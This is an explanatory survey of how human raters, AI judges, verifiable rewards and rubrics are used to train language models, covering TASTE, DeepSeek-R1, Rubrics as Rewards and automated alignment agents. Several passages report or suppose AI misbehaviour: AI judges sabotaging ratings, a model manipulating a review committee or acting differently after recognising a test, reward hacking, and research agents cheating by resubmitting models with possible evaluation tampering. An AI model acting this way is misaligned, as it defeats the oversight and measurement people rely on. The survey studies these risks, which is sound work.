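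In a later round with the same pool of raters, now more practised, an unaided individual was right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate than working alone. Sending the low-confidence sentences to people still helped, bringing overall accuracy to 90.3%. Choosing which cases people see therefore seems likely to help for longer than any particular form of assistance, at least until the AI overtakes people on those cases as well.

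### Judging research ideas

Developers increasingly want AI judges for work that no program can check and on which experts disagree. One example is AI safety research, much of which Anthropic may want AI systems to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent an average of about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

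At first their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement was about substance, such as whether a technique would work on other problems, but in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements the researchers held with strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimated human agreement on them at 77%.

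The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. The worst matched it on about 41%, and almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though both ranked among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Two faults explain part of the result. The first is position bias, already seen in 2023. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so they averaged over both orders. The second is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other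 18 right. Hiding the question from the models improved their results on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers should be read cautiously, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. The human score also comes from pairs chosen because somebody felt sure about them. Before discussion, the researchers could hardly predict one another's judgments. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points either way. The test shows that these models are poor at predicting what experts think after a discussion, but not that an expert working alone for a few minutes would do much better.

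*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a related weakness in an older model, GPT-4.1, also on research proposals. The model's scores were closer to the human panel's than the study's human baseline was, with an average error of 0.48 points compared with 0.57. But it ranked the proposals less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.42 compared with 0.58, and ranking matters more for training a reward model. A judge that gives every proposal a middling score can have a low average error without identifying the best one.

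### Could a model stand in for the committee?

If AI judges keep improving, there may eventually be no cases that people judge better. Jain and colleagues still expect people to be necessary, because AI ability is uneven and a policy that has learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses may still fail to fool a person. A capable AI judge might also sabotage its own ratings, and institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than dishonest machines.

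Their most ambitious argument is that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions of human preference. Sophie Bridgers, one of the paper's two lead authors, later explained that nothing counts as a human value unless people hold it, so people have to confirm what an AI system has learned. She said this doesn't mean people are good at describing their values or acting on them.

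One critic agreed that information about human values comes from people but denied that developers must keep consulting them. People are inconsistent, and their conclusions can change with how a question is framed or what they happen to have read, so it is unclear what making them "more accurate" would mean. The critic also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system like any other. A model that was good enough at prediction could work out what the committee would say and use that as its feedback, making the meeting unnecessary. Holding it might even be riskier, because an AI system could manipulate the people in the room.

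Bridgers asked in reply how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Somebody would have to compare it with what people actually say, and repeat the comparison as values changed. A system that could recognise a test might also behave differently afterwards. But Bridgers accepted that if a model passed such checks, developers could ask people for much less.

With that concession, both sides can imagine people giving up most routine labelling, but they disagree about whether the checking ever ends. Bridgers has the stronger case for now, because MT-Bench, the fact-checking study and TASTE all had to use human judgements to find out how good their AI judges were. The critic's point about inconsistency is harder to answer. An hour of conversation changed what the TASTE researchers preferred, and OpenAI's users and expert testers reacted differently to the same model. Anyone who trains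 a model to predict human judgement has to decide which of these judgements it should predict. Bridgers favours deliberation among carefully chosen people, with AI helping them to notice biases and find common ground. The critic proposes that the AI learn an account of human values that allows for people's disagreements. Neither side has tested its proposal.

If complementarity fails and AI alone consistently beats people and AI together, which Jain and colleagues call "the default trajectory", they see little reason to keep people in most decisions. They also expect complementarity to become harder to study, because researchers will run out of experts whose labels are clearly better than the AI's.

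In 2026, researchers who had worked on complementarity at Google DeepMind left to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving provided $7 million for its first year and pledged another $4 million. Sampura plans to spend its first six months building better judges by combining people and AI. Its founders observe that most research on oversight now uses language models in place of human judges. They attribute this partly to lower cost and greater speed, and partly to many researchers expecting the human role to shrink as AI matches or exceeds people on most tasks. The founders hold similar views, but think people will have complementary strengths for many years. They also warn that even a perfect judge can only apply the specification it is given, and that a policy can exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

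## What did rewards checked by programs change, and what work was left to people?

For some tasks, a program can check answers without a human rater or an AI judge. It can compare the policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run the tests that come with a coding problem. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. People still have to choose the problems beforehand and decide what counts as correct.

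Researchers had used rewards checked by programs to train models on mathematics and code before *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). That paper named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and made it one stage in training a general-purpose assistant.

### A program in place of the reward model

Tülu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The team kept the usual objective of RLHF but put a program where the reward model had been. Training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

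v(x, y) − β × KL

Here x is the prompt and y is the policy's answer. The program's reward, v, is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. KL is the same measure of drift that RLHF uses, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drift.

This stage came last, after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on synthetic preference data. It used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with a condition that a program could check, such as a word limit.

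On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 59.9 before this stage and 67.3 after it. Nearly half of that gain made up for a drop during preference training, before which the model had scored 63.4. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points and the 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.7. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because the training problems included MATH's own training set and the team chose which saved version of each model to release partly by its benchmark scores.

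Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the program's, but the program's scores alone worked better. However, a program that only counts words gives full marks to a useless answer of the right length, and the team found cases of over-optimisation on prompts with conditions of this kind. Letting the policy drift further from its starting point also tended to lower its average score across all the benchmarks.

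### Scoring answers against one another

The Tülu 3 team used a training algorithm that needs a second large model to estimate how much reward the policy should expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided this with group-relative policy optimisation. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer is scored against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

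Suppose the policy gives four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer scores 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change the policy.

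A correct answer scores higher when fewer answers in its group are correct. DeepSeek used groups of 16, in which a single correct answer scores +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal, so training needs problems that the policy solves only some of the time. The score applies to the whole answer, including the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores as high as a sound argument.

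### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), released in January 2025 and revised a year later, used this method on a much larger scale. Its first model, R1-Zero, was trained without supervised fine-tuning, starting from a base model that had only learned to predict text. The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off its reasoning in the required format.

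Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, so programs checked about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that the model developed without being taught, but their own decisions had some part in it. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length, which brought a jump in both length and accuracy.

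The DeepSeek-R1 paper argues that training on human-written reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of its examples, partly because people tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without such examples after pretraining. It still depended on human reasoning, because its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web. Some of those web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

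R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using theirs as examples, and people checked the results. The team did this mainly for commercial reasons, because users like reasoning written in the first person, but warned that the style could lead users to trust the model too much. Annotators also checked model-written reasoning for other tasks, such as creative writing.

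R1's final stage mixed several kinds of reward. Programs still checked mathematics, code and logic. For helpfulness, the team trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier assistant. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because their position can sway AI judges. The team kept only clear preferences. Because AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, it made sure that preferred answers were not generally longer than rejected ones. A separate safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The paper does not identify who applied those labels.

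The team had already avoided learned reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking. To limit the same problem with preference rewards, it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. In a longer run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions (IFEval) | Preferred by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
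|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | verifiable rewards only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | fine-tuning on the rewritten reasoning | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | verifiable rewards | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | mixed rewards | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at mathematics but much better at following instructions and writing answers that an AI judge preferred. The last column needs some caution because R1 had been trained to write answers that another AI judge preferred. Guo and colleagues attributed Dev1's low AIME score to the small number of training examples, so the score does not prove that human-style reasoning holds a model back.

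### Did the models learn to reason?

The main criticism is that developers have overstated the gains. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, accept that the method works but object to how researchers measure the gains. Some studies give the trained model more attempts at each problem than the model they compare it with. When Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, one small model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Most scores changed much less, and a few models did better than their developers had reported.

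Some models may also have seen the test problems before. Tu's team showed models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached the right answer 58% of the time on an older benchmark. It got none right on the 2025 AIME, which was too recent for it to have memorised. The AIME's greater difficulty could explain part of the drop, but a small Llama model got only 2.8% right on the older benchmark.

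Test questions in the training data are unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's improvement. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its training data because they overlapped with mathematics tests, though it admits that this would miss paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese competition that was newer than anything in the base model's training text.

A third problem is that the reward can encourage guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess can only help. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, and its confidence matched its accuracy better, but it did only modestly well on the questions V3 had skipped. Among 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the number left unanswered fell from 2,492 to 63 with no gain in accuracy. A version trained only on R1's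 answers, through supervised fine-tuning, left almost as few unanswered, so verifiable rewards are not the only cause.

Researchers also disagree about whether the training adds abilities or only makes a model more likely to pick a good answer it could already produce. In several studies that Tu's team reviewed, the original model nearly caught up when it was allowed as many attempts as the trained one. Other studies found that longer training, or extra reward for unlikely correct answers, produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not. The dispute matters for predicting how far the method can go, but it matters less to users, who benefit from getting a correct answer on the first attempt even if the original model could have found it on the hundredth.

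### Problems, tests and rubrics

Guo and colleagues concluded that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Their mathematics set had 26,000 exam and competition problems with reference answers. They left out proofs because a program could not easily check them. The bug-fixing problems came from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and each had tests that the corrected program had to pass.

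Models already do some of the work of creating tests. DeepSeek gathered programming-contest problems whose original tests were not public and had a model write programs to generate new tests. The team discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then chose those that exposed errors in solutions known to be wrong. The reliability of the tests therefore depended on solutions that contestants had already submitted.

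Many useful tasks have no single correct answer, but a rubric can replace the answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In one version, an AI judge decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion and a program can check it.

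One example from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one for avoiding a common mistake (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that misses only the essential criterion of stating the safe dose still scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 81%, though a doctor would probably judge it more harshly. Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed sums brittle, and got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

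They tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. They trained a small open model on some of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
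| Clinicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did as well as the clinicians' when the model writing them could see a good answer, so approving one answer might take an expert less work than writing a dozen criteria. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and the same small OpenAI model served as judge in both training and testing, which favours models trained this way. On a separate multiple-choice science test, training with rubrics also gave a relative improvement of up to 7% over plain AI scoring.

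People may have more to add in predicting common mistakes. Removing the AI-written criteria about such mistakes made no difference to the score, and the researchers suspect that writing useful criteria of this kind takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

Rubrics can also help where answers are checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematical reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss. But an AI judge still has to apply the rubric, so the judge's errors carry over into the reward.

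### What happened to paid rating work

If people now contribute mostly expert knowledge, companies should need fewer general raters and more specialists. The clearest example is Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which in September 2025 laid off at least 500 people from the team that labelled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the company telling workers it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". xAI said it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

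That plan may not have lasted. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported the following June that the company had paused specialist hiring, but the report comes from a small investment site and deserves caution.

Job cuts at Google's contractors fit the pattern less well. More than 200 raters lost their jobs in August 2025, most of them at Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic. Many were "super raters", who needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. Google was reportedly developing a model to rate AI responses, and some workers feared that they had trained their own replacements. But many workers linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay and conditions, according to Goreja's (2025) summary of a WIRED investigation.

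It is also unclear how much these raters had shaped the models. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a statement in which Google described raters' scores as one of many measures of how well its systems work, and denied that they directly affect its models. If so, these raters were testing products, and their dismissal is weak evidence about who supplies training labels. The reports show that expertise did not guarantee a rater's job, but they are too few to establish a trend across the industry.

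### AI agents that design the training

Researchers have usually worked out for themselves how to train a model to do better on a measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models.

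Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluation tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark scored zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability.

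The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test of human guidance, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

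Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could tamper with the evaluation.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Tülu 3's developers had used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. However, the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same audit that was used to measure success.

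Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. The agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The researchers hope to automate some of the benchmark building too, with a model that predicts which failures are likely to appear next and a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test.
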